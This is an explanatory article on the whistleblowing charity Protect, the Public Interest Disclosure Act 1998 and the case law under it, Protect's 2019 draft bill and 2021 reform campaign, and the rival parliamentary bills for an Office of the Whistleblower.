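# Protect's campaign to reform UK whistleblowing law and its draft Whistleblowing Bill

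## Protect and the 1998 law it wants to change

Protect is a British charity that gives free, confidential legal advice to people who have seen wrongdoing at work and are unsure whether or how to report it. It helped bring about the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 (PIDA), under which whistleblowers in Great Britain can claim compensation when an employer punishes them for speaking up. Since 2019 Protect has campaigned to overhaul the Act, first with its own draft bill and later with amendments to the government's Employment Rights Bill.

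The charity began in 1993 as Public Concern at Work. By then, public inquiries into several disasters had found that staff knew of the dangers but either felt unable to raise them or raised them without result. ACCA (2019), the accountancy body, cites the sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise and the collapse of the bank BCCI. The ferry sank in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Staff had warned of that risk five times. By 2018 the charity had supported more than 40,000 people. It also sells employers training and help with their whistleblowing procedures.

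PIDA started as a private member's bill, which the MP Richard Shepherd introduced in 1997 after two other MPs had tried and failed. The main employers' bodies and the Trades Union Congress all supported it. Counsel, the barristers' magazine, quotes Shepherd's hope that organisations would deal with "the message not the messenger". The bill became law in July 1998 and took effect a year later. Protect describes its own part in the lobbying as "instrumental".

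The new name took effect on 10 September 2018, shortly before the charity's 25th anniversary. Its chief executive, Francesca West, said the charity chose the name because it aims to protect workers' rights, organisations' reputations and wider society (Protect, 2018). A spokeswoman told Civil Society News that the change came out of a review of how the charity reaches whistleblowers (*Whistleblowing charity changes name to Protect*, 2018). The charity had tested the name in surveys of corporate clients, whistleblowers and the public, and put the cost of the work at £8,000 to £10,000. It also said it would start lobbying for reform of PIDA later that year.

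### How a claim works

PIDA added sections to the Employment Rights Act 1996 that let whistleblowers bring claims for retaliation in an employment tribunal. The claimant must be a "worker" who made a "protected disclosure" and suffered because of it.

"Worker" covers every employee and anyone else who has contracted to do work personally for a business that is not their own client or customer. For whistleblowing, it also includes agency workers, many trainees, student nurses, police constables and self-employed NHS doctors and dentists. The government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*, published in April 2026, lists volunteers, non-executive directors, members of the armed forces, intelligence agency staff and most self-employed people as unlikely to be protected. Job applicants are protected only when they apply for certain NHS posts. If a charity drops a volunteer treasurer after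 she reports missing money, she probably has no claim.

A worker's report must meet a test that the Employment Appeal Tribunal broke into five elements in a case published by ICLR, the law reporters. The worker must disclose information. She must believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of the kinds of wrongdoing on the statutory list, and each belief must be reasonable. The list originally had six entries: criminal offences, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, dangers to health and safety, damage to the environment, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. It now also includes sexual harassment.

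A reasonable belief can be wrong. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College*, a 2007 Court of Appeal case, an employee reported what he took to be criminal incitement to religious hatred. No such offence existed at the time, but his disclosure still qualified because he had reasonable grounds for thinking it did.

The conditions get stricter the further a report travels from the workplace. A report to the employer, or to a lawyer in the course of taking legal advice, needs only the five elements. For a report to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body that the law names to receive reports, the worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true. Going to a newspaper or posting on social media is much riskier because more conditions apply. The worker must again reasonably believe that the information is substantially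 true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. She must also meet one of three further conditions: she has already told her employer or a prescribed person; she has good reason to fear retaliation or, where no prescribed person exists, the destruction of evidence; or the failure is "exceptionally serious", a phrase that the Act leaves to tribunals to interpret.

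What a claimant must prove about the employer's motives depends on whether the employer dismissed them. Harmful treatment short of dismissal, such as demotion or bullying, is a "detriment", and any worker can claim for it. The claim succeeds if the disclosure materially influenced the treatment, meaning that its influence was more than trivial. A dismissed employee can claim automatic unfair dismissal, but the test is stricter. Under *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 103A* (1996), the disclosure must be "the reason (or, if more than one, the principal reason)" for the dismissal. Both claims are available from the first day of the job, and compensation is uncapped. A dismissed employee can also ask for interim relief, which continues her salary until the final hearing.

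In written submissions to the Supreme Court, Protect (2026) illustrated the difference with an imaginary employee who is repeatedly rude and disruptive and then reports a fraud. Her employer dismisses her mainly for the rudeness and partly for the report, so her claim for automatic unfair dismissal fails. She would have won if the employer had demoted her for the same reasons.

Thompsons Solicitors describes a similar case, in which a Mr Mott told his manager that the company was breaking care regulations and health and safety law. The next day, the company told him he was at risk of redundancy. He won at the employment tribunal, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal sent the case back, partly because the first tribunal had applied the "materially influences" test to a dismissal.

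Dismissed employees have had a way round the stricter test since 2018, when the Court of Appeal decided *Timis v Osipov*, another case in which Protect intervened. On the usual reading, the judgment lets them sue the colleague who decided to dismiss them for the *detriment* of dismissal, and hold the employer liable for the colleague's act, so that the easier test applies. This route may not last, because in November 2025 the Court of Appeal, hearing two cases together, disagreed with *Osipov* but held that it was bound to follow it. The UK Supreme Court (2026) heard the employers' appeals on 21 May 2026. In *Rice v Wicked Vision and Barton Turns Ltd v Treadwell* (2026), 42BR, the chambers of one of the barristers involved, said it expected judgment in the following months.

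PIDA also limits gagging terms. Under section 43J, any term in an agreement between worker and employer is void so far as it would stop the worker making a protected disclosure. This applies to employment contracts and to the settlements that end disputes, whether or not they are called non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). The rule covers only protected disclosures, so a worker who has signed an NDA and wants to talk to a journalist still has to work out whether she meets the conditions for going public. In *Government announces ‘biggest workplace reforms for over 20 years’*, Protect described section 43J as little known and little used, and asked for plainer wording and a duty on lawyers to explain it to clients who are about to settle.

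### What the Act leaves out

The 1998 law gives a worker a claim only after her employer has sacked her or otherwise harmed her, and Protect argues that by then "it is often too late". The prospect of a tribunal claim gives employers only an indirect reason to behave well beforehand. In a 2018 YouGov survey that Protect helped to run, 23% of working adults said that fear of reprisals would keep them from speaking up.

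Employers also have no legal duty to have a whistleblowing policy or to act on a report, according to the government's guidance. An employer who ignores a warning about a dangerous machine but does not punish the worker who gave it has not broken PIDA, although other laws may well require the employer to make the machine safe. Finance is the main exception. *Whistleblower protection and proposals for reform* (White and Day, 2024) explains that firms covered by the financial regulators' whistleblowing rules must have internal procedures and appoint a senior "whistleblowing champion" to oversee them.

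How much this matters depends on how often employers ignore reports. The best-known figure comes from a study of 1,000 cases that the charity published with the University of Greenwich in May 2013, in which 74% of the whistleblowers said they had been ignored when they first raised their concern. The study relies on the whistleblowers' side of the story, so it is weak evidence about the typical employer. It also found that most people raise a concern only once or twice before giving up, so it is important how employers handle the first report. Protect later made a duty to investigate one of its central demands.

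### Reform efforts before 2019

The charity did not ask for such a duty in 2013. That February it set up the WhistleblowingOmmission, an inquiry led by Sir Anthony Hooper, a former Court of Appeal judge. (Protect's 2019 bill uses a similar name for a different body, a proposed public regulator with powers to investigate and fine.) Hooper's eight commissioners included a banker, a trade union official and two well-known whistleblowers. They received 142 responses to their consultation, and the vast majority of respondents thought that PIDA was not working as intended.

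The report, Public Concern at Work's *The Whistleblowing Commission* (2013), made 25 recommendations. The commissioners wanted the easier causation test used for detriment claims to apply to dismissals too. They wanted PIDA to cover more people, including volunteers, job applicants, non-executive directors, foster carers and clergy. They also proposed a clearer version of section 43J. They thought it undesirable, "at least at the present time", to require employers by statute to have whistleblowing arrangements, and instead proposed a code of practice that tribunals would have to take into account. Respondents liked the idea of a central whistleblowing body or ombudsman but could not agree on what it should look like, and the commissioners left it to further research. The charity endorsed all of this, so its later demands for a statutory duty and a regulator mark a change of position.

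The government had just made some smaller changes through the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013. The Act made employers liable when a whistleblower's colleagues retaliated. It also widened the definition of "worker" to cover more NHS staff and gave ministers the power to extend it further. Workers who made a disclosure in bad faith no longer lost their whole claim, but a tribunal could cut their compensation by up to 25%.

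The commissioners were worried about one change, the public interest condition, which had not been in the original Act. Ministers added it to undo a 2001 ruling, *Parkins v Sodexho*, which had let employees claim whistleblower protection for complaints about their own contracts. The commissioners predicted uncertainty and more litigation, and asked for guidance on what "public interest" meant. When the government later announced employment reforms after Matthew Taylor's review of modern working practices, Protect's head of policy called them "modest reforms at best" for whistleblowers.

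The charity was also trying to widen the law through the courts by intervening in other people's cases. The public interest condition reached the Court of Appeal in *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017). Mohamed Nurmohamed, who ran the Mayfair office of the estate agent Chestertons, told his managers that the firm was misstating its costs by £2 million to £3 million, and that this reduced the commission of more than 100 senior managers, including him. Chestertons dismissed him, and argued that a dispute over pay is a private matter however many colleagues it affects. The charity argued that a disclosure should count as being in the public interest if it serves anyone besides the person making it. Workers would then know before they spoke whether their disclosure met the condition.

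Lord Justice Underhill rejected the charity's rule as mechanistic. He pointed out that under it, a worker's complaint about his own holiday pay would become protected merely because the firm had hired a second person with the same problem. He also refused to treat the employer's rule as absolute. He said tribunals should look at all the circumstances, including how many people the wrongdoing affects, how seriously it affects them, whether it was deliberate and who the wrongdoer is. Nurmohamed kept his victory, and the four factors now appear in the government's guidance. Protect's 2020 article *Unpacked* lists this case among those where the charity's interventions "developed the law in practice". That description is generous to Protect, since the court rejected its argument and took the four factors from Nurmohamed's own barrister, James Laddie, who later helped Protect with its bill.

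The charity did better in *Day v Health Education England & Ors* (2017), also published by Employment Cases Update. Chris Day, a trainee doctor, said he had suffered for reporting dangerous understaffing at a London hospital. His employer was the hospital trust, but he also wanted to sue Health Education England, the national body that ran his training and placed him there. The wider definition of "worker" applies to someone who "is not a worker" under the ordinary one, so the Employment Appeal Tribunal had held that Day's contract with the trust ruled him out. The Court of Appeal rejected this literal reading, under which an agency nurse would lose her protection at the hospital if she also waited tables in the evening. It adopted the reading that Day and the charity had proposed, under which someone who is a worker for one body in the ordinary sense is barred from using the wider definition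 only against that body. The court sent the case to a fresh tribunal to decide, as a question of fact, whether Health Education England had enough say over Day's terms to count as his employer.

Claire Gilham's case exposed a different kind of gap, the exclusion of judges. Gilham, a district judge, had complained about insecure courtrooms and a growing workload after budget cuts, and said she was then bullied. In *Gilham (Appellant) v Ministry of Justice (Respondent)* (2019), the UK Supreme Court agreed with the ministry that a judge holds a statutory office and does not work under a contract, so she was not a "worker" on the ordinary reading of the law. But it held unanimously that excluding judges breached her human rights by discriminating against her in her freedom of expression. Protect had intervened to support that argument, according to its solicitors, Leigh Day (2019). The court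 read the definition of "worker" to include judges and sent her claim back to the tribunal.

The justices found no evidence that ministers or Parliament had ever considered whether judges should have this protection. Bob Matheson, Protect's head of advice, complained that the work of updating the law had fallen on whistleblowers like Gilham, who had already suffered for speaking up. Protect had launched its own draft bill earlier that month.

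## The draft bill of 2019 and the campaign launched in 2021

Protect launched its bill shortly before the Queen's Speech of 14 October 2019 and began looking for an MP to introduce it as a private member's bill, as PIDA had been. James Laddie QC and other lawyers had helped write the bill. Protect argued that piecemeal amendments had left PIDA with inconsistencies and loopholes, and that the UK risked falling behind newer laws in Ireland, Australia and the EU. Elizabeth Gardiner, then Protect's legal officer and later its chief executive, said in *WIN Members gearing up for new EU Law* (2019) that the charity would approach ministers and MPs after the December general election. About two years later, Counsel reported that the bill still had no parliamentary sponsor.

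Protect wanted the UK to treat the EU Whistleblowing Directive, which received its final approval that same October, as a minimum. The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law they learn of through work. According to the law firm Wrigleys, that includes freelancers, suppliers, non-executive directors, trustees, volunteers, unpaid trainees and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who help them. Employers with 50 or more staff must set up internal reporting channels and give feedback. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, adds that the Directive sets standards for regulators and shields whistleblowers from liability, including for defamation and breach of confidence. Its subject matter is narrower than that of PIDA, which covers breaches of any legal obligation. Member states had until 17 December 2021 to comply, but the UK had left the EU by then, so the Directive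 never bound it.

The full text of Protect's draft is no longer easy to find. The main accounts of its contents are Protect's own summaries, one of which quotes a clause, and the article in Counsel. These accounts differ on some details, perhaps because Protect kept inviting comments and planned to relaunch the bill in autumn 2020.

### Who and what the bill would cover

Gardiner's stated aim was to protect everyone who raises a concern "in a work-related context". The bill would extend protection to volunteers, job applicants, the self-employed, non-executive directors, trustees, foster carers, clergy, suppliers and partners in firms. Counsel describes the list as non-exhaustive, so courts could add kinds of work the drafters had not thought of. Under the bill, someone in Claire Gilham's position might not have needed a human rights argument to have their claim heard.

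Some of the new protection would go to people who have not blown the whistle. Protect's *Campaign for a new Whistleblowing Bill* proposes covering anyone an employer wrongly takes for the whistleblower and anyone still considering a report. Counsel also proposes covering people who receive or investigate a disclosure, such as a compliance officer whose findings embarrass the board. Relatives and partners who suffer because of someone else's disclosure could bring a separate legal claim.

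Protect wanted to limit protection to the workplace. It argued that customers, patients' relatives and other service users may lack a whistleblower's inside knowledge, and that they are less exposed to retaliation because they have no job to lose. It also worried about disrupting the complaints systems they already have. This limit would sometimes look odd. For example, a parent who volunteers at a school could claim protection for reporting a danger there, but a parent who only drops off a child could not.

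The bill would also widen the list of wrongdoing. Protect said that callers to its advice line often raised reckless financial speculation, gross waste or mismanagement of public money, and serious abuse of authority, none of which PIDA lists. Its summary of the campaign also includes breaches of the employer's own policies. This could be the broadest addition, since employers have policies on so many subjects, and the public interest condition would presumably be needed to exclude minor disputes, such as those over dress codes. The bill would protect disclosures to trade union representatives too.

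### Duties on employers and regulators

PIDA already gives an employer a defence if it took all reasonable steps to stop its staff retaliating, but this matters only if a whistleblower sues. Protect's bill would turn this into a standing duty. Its published clause requires all employers "to take reasonable steps to prevent detrimental treatment" of anyone who has made a protected disclosure or is believed to have made one. The duty also covers retaliation by third parties, so an employer could not ignore a supplier harassing one of its staff.

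A second set of duties would apply only to employers with 50 or more employees, the same threshold as in the Directive. Protect's *Reform 2* lists internal reporting channels, a senior person responsible for them, confidentiality, feedback to the whistleblower and training. It also includes the prevention of victimisation here, although the published clause applies to employers of every size. The list does not yet contain a separate duty to investigate. The feedback duty would create a less direct obligation, because it is hard to tell a whistleblower honestly about the outcome without having looked into the matter.

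Kyran Kanda, an adviser at Protect, argued that good employers would not find any of this a burden. He cited American research by Stubben and Welch, who found that firms that actively used their internal reporting systems faced fewer legal claims and paid less to settle them. This supports his argument but does not prove it. A firm that chooses to use its reporting system may be better managed in other ways, and a firm that sets one up to avoid a fine may not get the same results.

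Regulators would also have to meet standards. Prescribed persons would need to keep reports confidential and give feedback unless a risk assessment found a serious risk of harm to someone. At present a whistleblower can bring a claim against an employer but not against a regulator that mishandles a report. According to Protect's *Whistleblowing regulator, Commissioner or Ombudsman?*, there were more than 90 prescribed persons in 2020, and few outside finance and health had robust procedures. Most dealt only with the alleged wrongdoing and took no interest in what had happened to the person who reported it.

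### The Whistleblowing Commissioner

A new public body, the Whistleblowing Commissioner or Commission, would enforce these duties. It would write the standards for employers and regulators, investigate when they mishandled a concern or mistreated a whistleblower, and publish an annual report on breaches. Protect also wanted it to take up the original concern if other bodies had failed to act or no suitable regulator existed. Someone in a lightly regulated industry could then report a danger to the new body instead of only to the employer or the press.

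The bill would let the Commissioner impose civil fines, but only if the Secretary of State created them after the bill had passed. It contains no criminal penalties. Protect wanted fines to rise with an organisation's turnover. The law firm Devonshires compares this to the fines for breaking data protection rules, and says Protect also suggested breaches could affect an organisation's registration, inspections and ratings.

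Under Protect's proposals, the Commissioner would not advise whistleblowers, because the charity saw a conflict of interest in one body both advising them and investigating their concerns. Tribunals would continue to decide compensation. Protect did not want to lose two decades of case law, and it pointed out that people often bring whistleblowing claims alongside others, such as claims for unpaid wages or discrimination, which would still have to go to a tribunal.

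### Tribunal claims and gagging clauses

The bill would extend the time limit for bringing a claim from three months to six. It would also provide legal aid, which whistleblowers could get for employment claims only if they also involved discrimination. A claimant who wins usually cannot recover legal costs from the employer, so the lack of legal aid hurts even people with strong cases. The barrister John Bowers, who made similar proposals in *Whistling in the wind* (2021), wrote that only 12% of whistleblowing cases that reach a tribunal succeed. He also wanted judges to be able to protect claimants from paying the other side's costs.

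Interim relief, which PIDA offers only to dismissed employees who apply within seven days, would extend to detriments. Counsel's examples are reversing a demotion or suspension, or stopping an employer from sending a bad reference, until the full hearing. Tribunals could also recommend steps to repair the harm, and could increase the compensation if the employer did not take them.

Protect proposed template wording for gagging clauses in settlement agreements, so that people would see the exception for protected disclosures in the document they were about to sign.

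If a self-employed electrician warned one of her dozen clients that the wiring in its warehouse could start a fire, and the company cancelled her contract, her claim under PIDA would probably fail before the tribunal looked at the warning or the reason for the cancellation. The company is a client of her business, so she is not its worker. PIDA's extended definition of "worker" includes agency workers and some individual contractors, through what Pigott, writing for lawyers, calls a "complex web of provisions". She might therefore have had a claim if an agency had sent her to do the same job.

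Under Protect's bill, the electrician could sue. The cancellation would be a detriment and, assuming the bill kept PIDA's test, she would win if her warning had materially influenced the decision to cancel. She would have six months to start her claim and could ask the tribunal to restore the contract until the hearing. The Commissioner could separately investigate what the company had done about the wiring and fine the company if it had broken the new standards. She would still face the usual difficulty with evidence, because if the company said it had found someone cheaper, the tribunal would have to decide whether to believe it.

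### Job applicants and the boundary today

Protect's bill never became law, so courts have continued to decide case by case who counts as a worker. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that a partner in a law firm could be a worker. The Employment Appeal Tribunal later found a strong argument for protecting charity trustees, in a case that Dr Nigel MacLennan brought after losing his role at a charity. But in April 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled against a job applicant in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council*.

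Phyllis Sullivan applied for two jobs at the council and got neither. She then complained about her interviews and wrote to her MP, alleging, among other things, financial irregularities at a charitable trust. One of the trustees had been on the interview panel. The council investigated, found her complaint unsubstantiated and refused to let her take it to a further review. She claimed that this refusal was a detriment imposed because she had written to her MP. Because she was neither a worker nor an applicant for an NHS post, she had to argue that the law discriminated against other job applicants with respect to their freedom of expression, much as Gilham had argued for judges. Protect intervened to support the general argument and took no position on her case.

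All three judges rejected it. McCombie and Simpson (2025), who represented the council, explain that the court did not consider an applicant comparable to a worker, because an applicant has no job and no employer. The court also found that Sullivan was not comparable to an NHS applicant. Parliament had protected NHS applicants in 2015 to deal with a specific patient safety problem, and the court held that it could do so without dealing with every other sector at once. The judges accepted that being a job applicant can be a "status" under discrimination law, but this did not help her because any difference in treatment was justified.

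The result differs from Gilham's largely because nobody seems to have considered judges, whereas Parliament had considered job applicants and chosen to protect only some of them. The court gave that choice substantial weight. It also said it could not have read the Act to cover all applicants anyway, because that would conflict with a basic feature of the legislation. The same reasoning may make it harder for other excluded groups to win in court if ministers have considered protecting them and decided against it.

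Sullivan's case was a poor test of blacklisting, the problem that most concerns Protect. She wrote to her MP after the council had turned her down, so she could not say that it had rejected her for whistleblowing. The court also found that her claim concerned the trust and had nothing to do with her job applications. But its ruling on the law also applies to an engineer whom a prospective employer rejects because she reported her previous one. Real Employment Law Advice's *Job Applicants cannot claim Whistleblowing Protection rules Court of Appeal* notes that existing staff, by contrast, can claim if their employer refuses them a promotion or an internal transfer because they blew the whistle. Protect called the judgment disappointing and said it was now up to Parliament to change the law.

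### The Covid-19 study

Protect gained new evidence for its campaign during the pandemic. *The Best Warning System*, which it published in October 2020, examined calls to its advice line about Covid-19. The sample was 638 anonymised cases from 23 March to 30 September 2020, according to HRreview's *Government pledges to review laws around whistleblowing*. About 62% concerned furlough fraud, in which employers claimed government wage support for staff who were working. Another 34% concerned risks to public safety, such as missing protective equipment.

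Based on what callers told the advisers, the study found that employers had ignored 41% of the whistleblowers and that 20% had lost their jobs. Devonshires accordingly writes that 41% "believed" their employers had ignored them. Nobody asked the employers, some of whom may have been investigating without telling the whistleblower. Protect's press release said that employers dismissed the 20% "for" raising concerns, but the data support only the wording in the report's summary, "after". The figures also describe cases at the time of the call, and some will have turned out better or worse later.

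The bigger problem is that callers will include too many people with bad experiences, because someone whose manager thanks them and fixes the fault has little reason to contact a whistleblowing charity. The 41% therefore cannot be a reliable estimate for British whistleblowers in general, but people soon began to use it as one. Bowers quoted the parliamentary group on whistleblowing as saying that employers ignore 41% of whistleblowers and dismiss 20%, with no mention of Covid-19 or an advice line. Whistleblower Network News made the same mistake when it headlined an article by Popovich (2020) *UK Organization Finds 41% of Whistleblowers Are Ignored By Employers*.

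In the study, Protect reported that 32% of managers and 21% of non-managers had lost their jobs, against 20% of all callers. An overall rate cannot be lower than the rates for both groups that make it up, so the charity must have calculated these percentages from different sets of cases. Managers may well have been at greater risk, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The advice line is more useful for comparing one year's callers with another's. Popovich reports that 39% of callers in 2019 said their employers had ignored them, and the difference from 41% could be chance. Protect's figure for 2024, from 3,336 cases of all kinds, was 40%. If similar people call each year, employers treated them about as badly during the pandemic as before and after it. The calls are also good evidence that particular problems exist. Gardiner described an office worker whose employer told her to stop making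 trouble when she pointed out that it had not done a Covid risk assessment. She and four colleagues caught the virus, and she was hospitalised.

The furlough cases also expose a weakness in the draft bill. Protect's *41% Whistleblowers' Covid concerns* reports that 76% of the callers about furlough fraud said their employer had between 1 and 49 employees. When Gardiner launched the next stage of the campaign, she used these workers to show what happens when a business has no channel for reports. She then proposed to require channels only from employers with 50 or more staff, which would have exempted most of the employers in her example.

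### "Let's Fix UK Whistleblowing Law"

Protect began its campaign, "Let's Fix UK Whistleblowing Law", on 20 April 2021. Nine days later it held a launch debate with two MPs, Margaret Hodge and Kevin Hollinrake, and Chris Day, the doctor whose case had widened the definition of worker. The campaign reduced the ten demands in Protect's summary of its bill to three. Protect wanted the law to cover more people, including volunteers, job applicants and trustees. It wanted legal standards for employers, with tougher enforcement against those who ignored or mistreated whistleblowers. It also wanted to make tribunal claims easier to bring.

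The Commissioner was no longer one of Protect's main demands. In a joint letter of September 2025, however, Protect (2025) still asked for a Commissioner with enforcement powers, this time as part of the government's new ethics and integrity commission.

Protect also commissioned a YouGov poll, which Gardiner (2021) used to argue for the second demand. It found that 76% of UK employees wanted the law to require employers to have whistleblowing rules and processes, and that 80% of the public favoured fines or other sanctions for breaching whistleblowing standards. Unlike the advice line's data, a poll isn't limited to people who chose to call, but it measures opinion rather than how employers behave. People also tend to agree with proposals for higher standards when the question does not mention a cost.

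The political timing looked promising at first. In March 2021 the government had said it would review the whistleblowing laws, after Protect published figures showing that the share of its callers who had been dismissed had risen to about one in four. Ministers had also promised an Employment Bill that could have carried some of the changes, but the Queen's Speech of 11 May, three weeks after the campaign's launch, did not include it.

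Protect has since added to its programme. Its *Legal Reform Campaign* now begins with a duty to investigate and sets out three further positions on what happens when an employer fights back. On NDAs, the charity wants section 43J to state clearly that no agreement can stop a whistleblower from raising a public interest concern. This would change the statute itself, so it goes further than template wording, and it is separate from the NDA rules Parliament enacted in 2025.

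Protect's second position is that the burden of proof should move to the employer once a whistleblower has shown that she made a disclosure and suffered for it. The employer would then have to prove that it had a justifiable reason for its actions. Employers hold most of the evidence about their own motives, and in the electrician's case the company would have to produce the cheaper quote. The main drawback is that an employer with a good reason but poor records could lose.

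Protect also wants a public interest defence for whistleblowers who face prosecution or a lawsuit for defamation or breach of confidence. PIDA's right to compensation is little help to someone whose employer is suing her. The charity's ten-point summary of the 2019 bill did not include such a defence, even though the Directive, which it called a minimum, protects whistleblowers from several kinds of liability. In 2022 Protect raised a similar worry that the National Security Bill could apply to someone who revealed a trade secret while exposing corruption.

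## The dispute over an Office of the Whistleblower

While Protect looked for an MP to sponsor its bill, other campaigners had theirs introduced in Parliament. Between January 2020 and December 2024, four parliamentarians introduced seven private members' bills to create a central whistleblowing body, usually called the Office of the Whistleblower. None became law. Protect supported the idea of a central body, but several of the bills would also have repealed PIDA, which Protect thought would leave whistleblowers worse off.

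### The rival bills

Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, first proposed the Office in 2017, in an amendment to another bill. Her own bill of January 2020 had the support of the all-party parliamentary group on whistleblowing, an informal group of MPs and peers that she co-chaired. The campaign group WhistleblowersUK helped with the bill's content. Georgina Halford-Hall (2022), who later wrote a report on the subject, was chief executive of WhistleblowersUK and the parliamentary group's director of strategy and policy. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, the 2020 bill did not get past its first reading, which is a formality.

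Kramer tried again in May 2021 with the two-page *Office of the Whistleblower Bill* (UK Parliament, 2021). The Office would monitor and direct bodies that ministers chose, keep a panel of accredited lawyers and advisers, run a support fund, and pay "financial redress" to people whose disclosures had harmed their careers. The bill left PIDA in place and relied on its definition of a protected disclosure, but the Office could consult on amending or replacing the Act. In *Baroness Kramer Office of the Whistleblower Bill update* (2021), Protect welcomed this new power but did not want a review of the law to wait for an Office that might take years to set up. When peers debated the bill that June, Kramer thanked both Protect and WhistleblowersUK for their support (Parallel Parliament, 2021). The bill lapsed at the end of the session.

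Dr Philippa Whitford, the Scottish National Party's health spokesperson in the Commons, had already proposed a more drastic change. Her *Public Interest Disclosure (Protection) Bill* (2020), which also lapsed, would have repealed PIDA and created a commission to set standards, advise whistleblowers, direct investigations and order redress. Whitford told MPs that she had put the bill together herself and had no problem with others improving it.

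The Conservative MP Mary Robinson, who chaired the parliamentary group after Kramer, brought a Whistleblowing Bill to the Commons on 26 April 2022. Kramer made her third attempt in June with the *Protection for Whistleblowing Bill*, which was far longer than her earlier bills and would have repealed PIDA. Baroness Altmann, a Conservative who supported it, said it mirrored Robinson's. The Lords gave it a second reading in December 2022, but it made no further progress. Robinson proposed an Office again in 2023, through an amendment to an economic crime bill, and introduced another *Whistleblowing Bill* in January 2024. Its long title, the formal summary of what a bill does, still included repealing PIDA and creating criminal offences.

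Gareth Snell, a Labour MP, introduced the most recent version of the Office of the Whistleblower Bill on 18 December 2024. In Parallel Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower* (2024), he argues that the Office could spot patterns that are missed when, for example, two employees report the same problem to different managers on successive days and nobody puts the reports together. MPs set the second reading for 25 April 2025, but it never took place. *Office of the Whistleblower Bill 2024-26*, also from Parallel Parliament, confirms that the bill fell when the session ended in 2026. Parliament's website lists no text for it. The long title in UK Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill* no longer mentions repeal or criminal offences, though Snell may have meant to include them in the text. WhistleblowersUK still lists the offences as part of the bill.

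The four plans whose contents are best known compare as follows:

| | Protect, 2019 | Kramer, 2020 and 2021 | Whitford, 2020 | Kramer, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDA | Amend | Keep, pending a review (2021) | Repeal | Repeal |
| Advice and investigation | Commissioner investigates but does not advise | Outside panel advises; no clear role in investigating | One body does both | One body does both |
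| Who awards compensation | Employment tribunal | The Office, alongside the tribunal | The commission | The Office, with a right of appeal |
| Penalties | Civil fines | None for employers | Civil fines up to £50,000; criminal offences | Civil fines up to £18 million; criminal offences |
| Who is protected | People at work, with a separate claim for relatives | Those PIDA covers | People beyond the workplace too | Anyone |

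### Repealing the 1998 Act

WhistleblowersUK begins its case for repealing PIDA by claiming, in *The Whistleblowing Bill*, that "whistleblowing is not an employment issue". An employment tribunal can compensate a nurse who lost her job after reporting unsafe staffing, but it cannot make the ward safe. On this view, PIDA turns a warning about danger to the public into a private dispute between the nurse and the hospital.

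The other argument for an Office is that tribunals have failed whistleblowers even at the job they are meant to do. In the December 2022 debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022), Kramer cited Dr Raj Mattu, a cardiologist who spent seven years and £1.48 million clearing his name and was awarded £1.22 million. She said lawyers had told her that a whistleblower needs at least £40,000 to reach a tribunal. Another peer put the average award at about £28,000. If both figures are right, a typical winner who pays their own lawyers loses money. Kramer also said that only 4% of whistleblowing claims succeed.

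In *Whistleblowers need employment rights*, Protect's legal director, Sybille Raphael, disputed the use of success rates. She wrote that whistleblowers do about as well as other tribunal claimants, and that the rates leave out settlements, which employers would have no reason to offer if whistleblowers had no right to sue. This is a fair objection to the 4% figure, which is also well below the 12% Bowers gave for cases reaching a tribunal. But a settlement is not always a success. Kramer said some whistleblowers settle because they are frightened and exhausted, and it is hard to tell how many do without knowing the terms.

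The cost figures are harder to dismiss, but they don't show that PIDA must be repealed. Protect proposes to address the costs through legal aid, a simpler test for dismissal and a shift in the burden of proof, all of which Parliament could add to the existing law. Kramer called PIDA "virtually unamendable" because it functions only within employment law. Parliament may indeed be unable to amend it to protect the general public, but it has already amended the Act to cover more workers and to make employers liable for retaliation by colleagues.

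The two sides also argued in the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, in 2022. Merrill April, a partner at the employment law firm CM Murray, wrote in May that an Office would support people even before they blew the whistle. She wanted penalties that would deter retaliation, and protection "beyond the employment field". Raphael replied, attacking Kramer's latest bill for repealing PIDA. April had written before Parliament published that bill and had treated reform of PIDA as a later step, so the two writers were partly discussing different bills.

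Raphael warned in her reply that repealing PIDA would open a "black hole", in which whistleblowers lost their employment rights before the new regulator existed. She described the repeal as immediate, but the bill would let ministers choose when the repeal took effect. They could keep PIDA until the Office was ready, though the bill would not require them to. Altmann raised the same concern and thought the Lords could deal with it in committee. A short amendment would probably have been enough.

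Raphael's other example is harder to answer. An accountant she calls Kate phoned the advice line the day after her employer dismissed her. Kate had reported interference with the company's accounts by people at the very top, and she faced a wait of about two years for a tribunal hearing. Raphael asked whether Kate would have to pause her claim while the Office decided if she was a whistleblower. The bill contains no such requirement, but it would abolish her claim for automatic unfair dismissal. If she had worked there long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, she might have had to pursue that claim in the tribunal while asking the Office for redress for the retaliation. The two bodies could then disagree about why she was dismissed.

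WhistleblowersUK's *The Office of the Whistleblower* (2026), a page of replies to critics, says that the employment tribunal "remains an alternative option". This would answer much of what Raphael said if whistleblowers kept their present claims. But WhistleblowersUK's *Whistleblowing Bill*, a draft from 2022, would repeal the sections of the Employment Rights Act 1996 that define protected disclosures and allow claims for detriment and automatic unfair dismissal. Whistleblowers could then bring only the tribunal claims open to any other worker. Kramer's 2025 amendment to the Employment Rights Bill would instead have rewritten parts of the 1996 Act.

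### Combining advice, investigation and redress

In its 2020 comparison of the bills, Protect objected that Whitford's commission would have a conflict of interest because it would advise whistleblowers, investigate their concerns and decide their redress. Protect had tried to avoid this conflict in its own plan. It also criticised Kramer's first bill for not explaining how the Office would deal with the wrongdoing itself.

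Kramer's 2022 bill fixed the second problem, because the Office could investigate a disclosure directly or refer it to a regulator, and employers would have to meet its standards for handling reports. It made the first problem worse, because the Office would also advise and support whistleblowers, prosecute people who harmed them, and decide on compensation.

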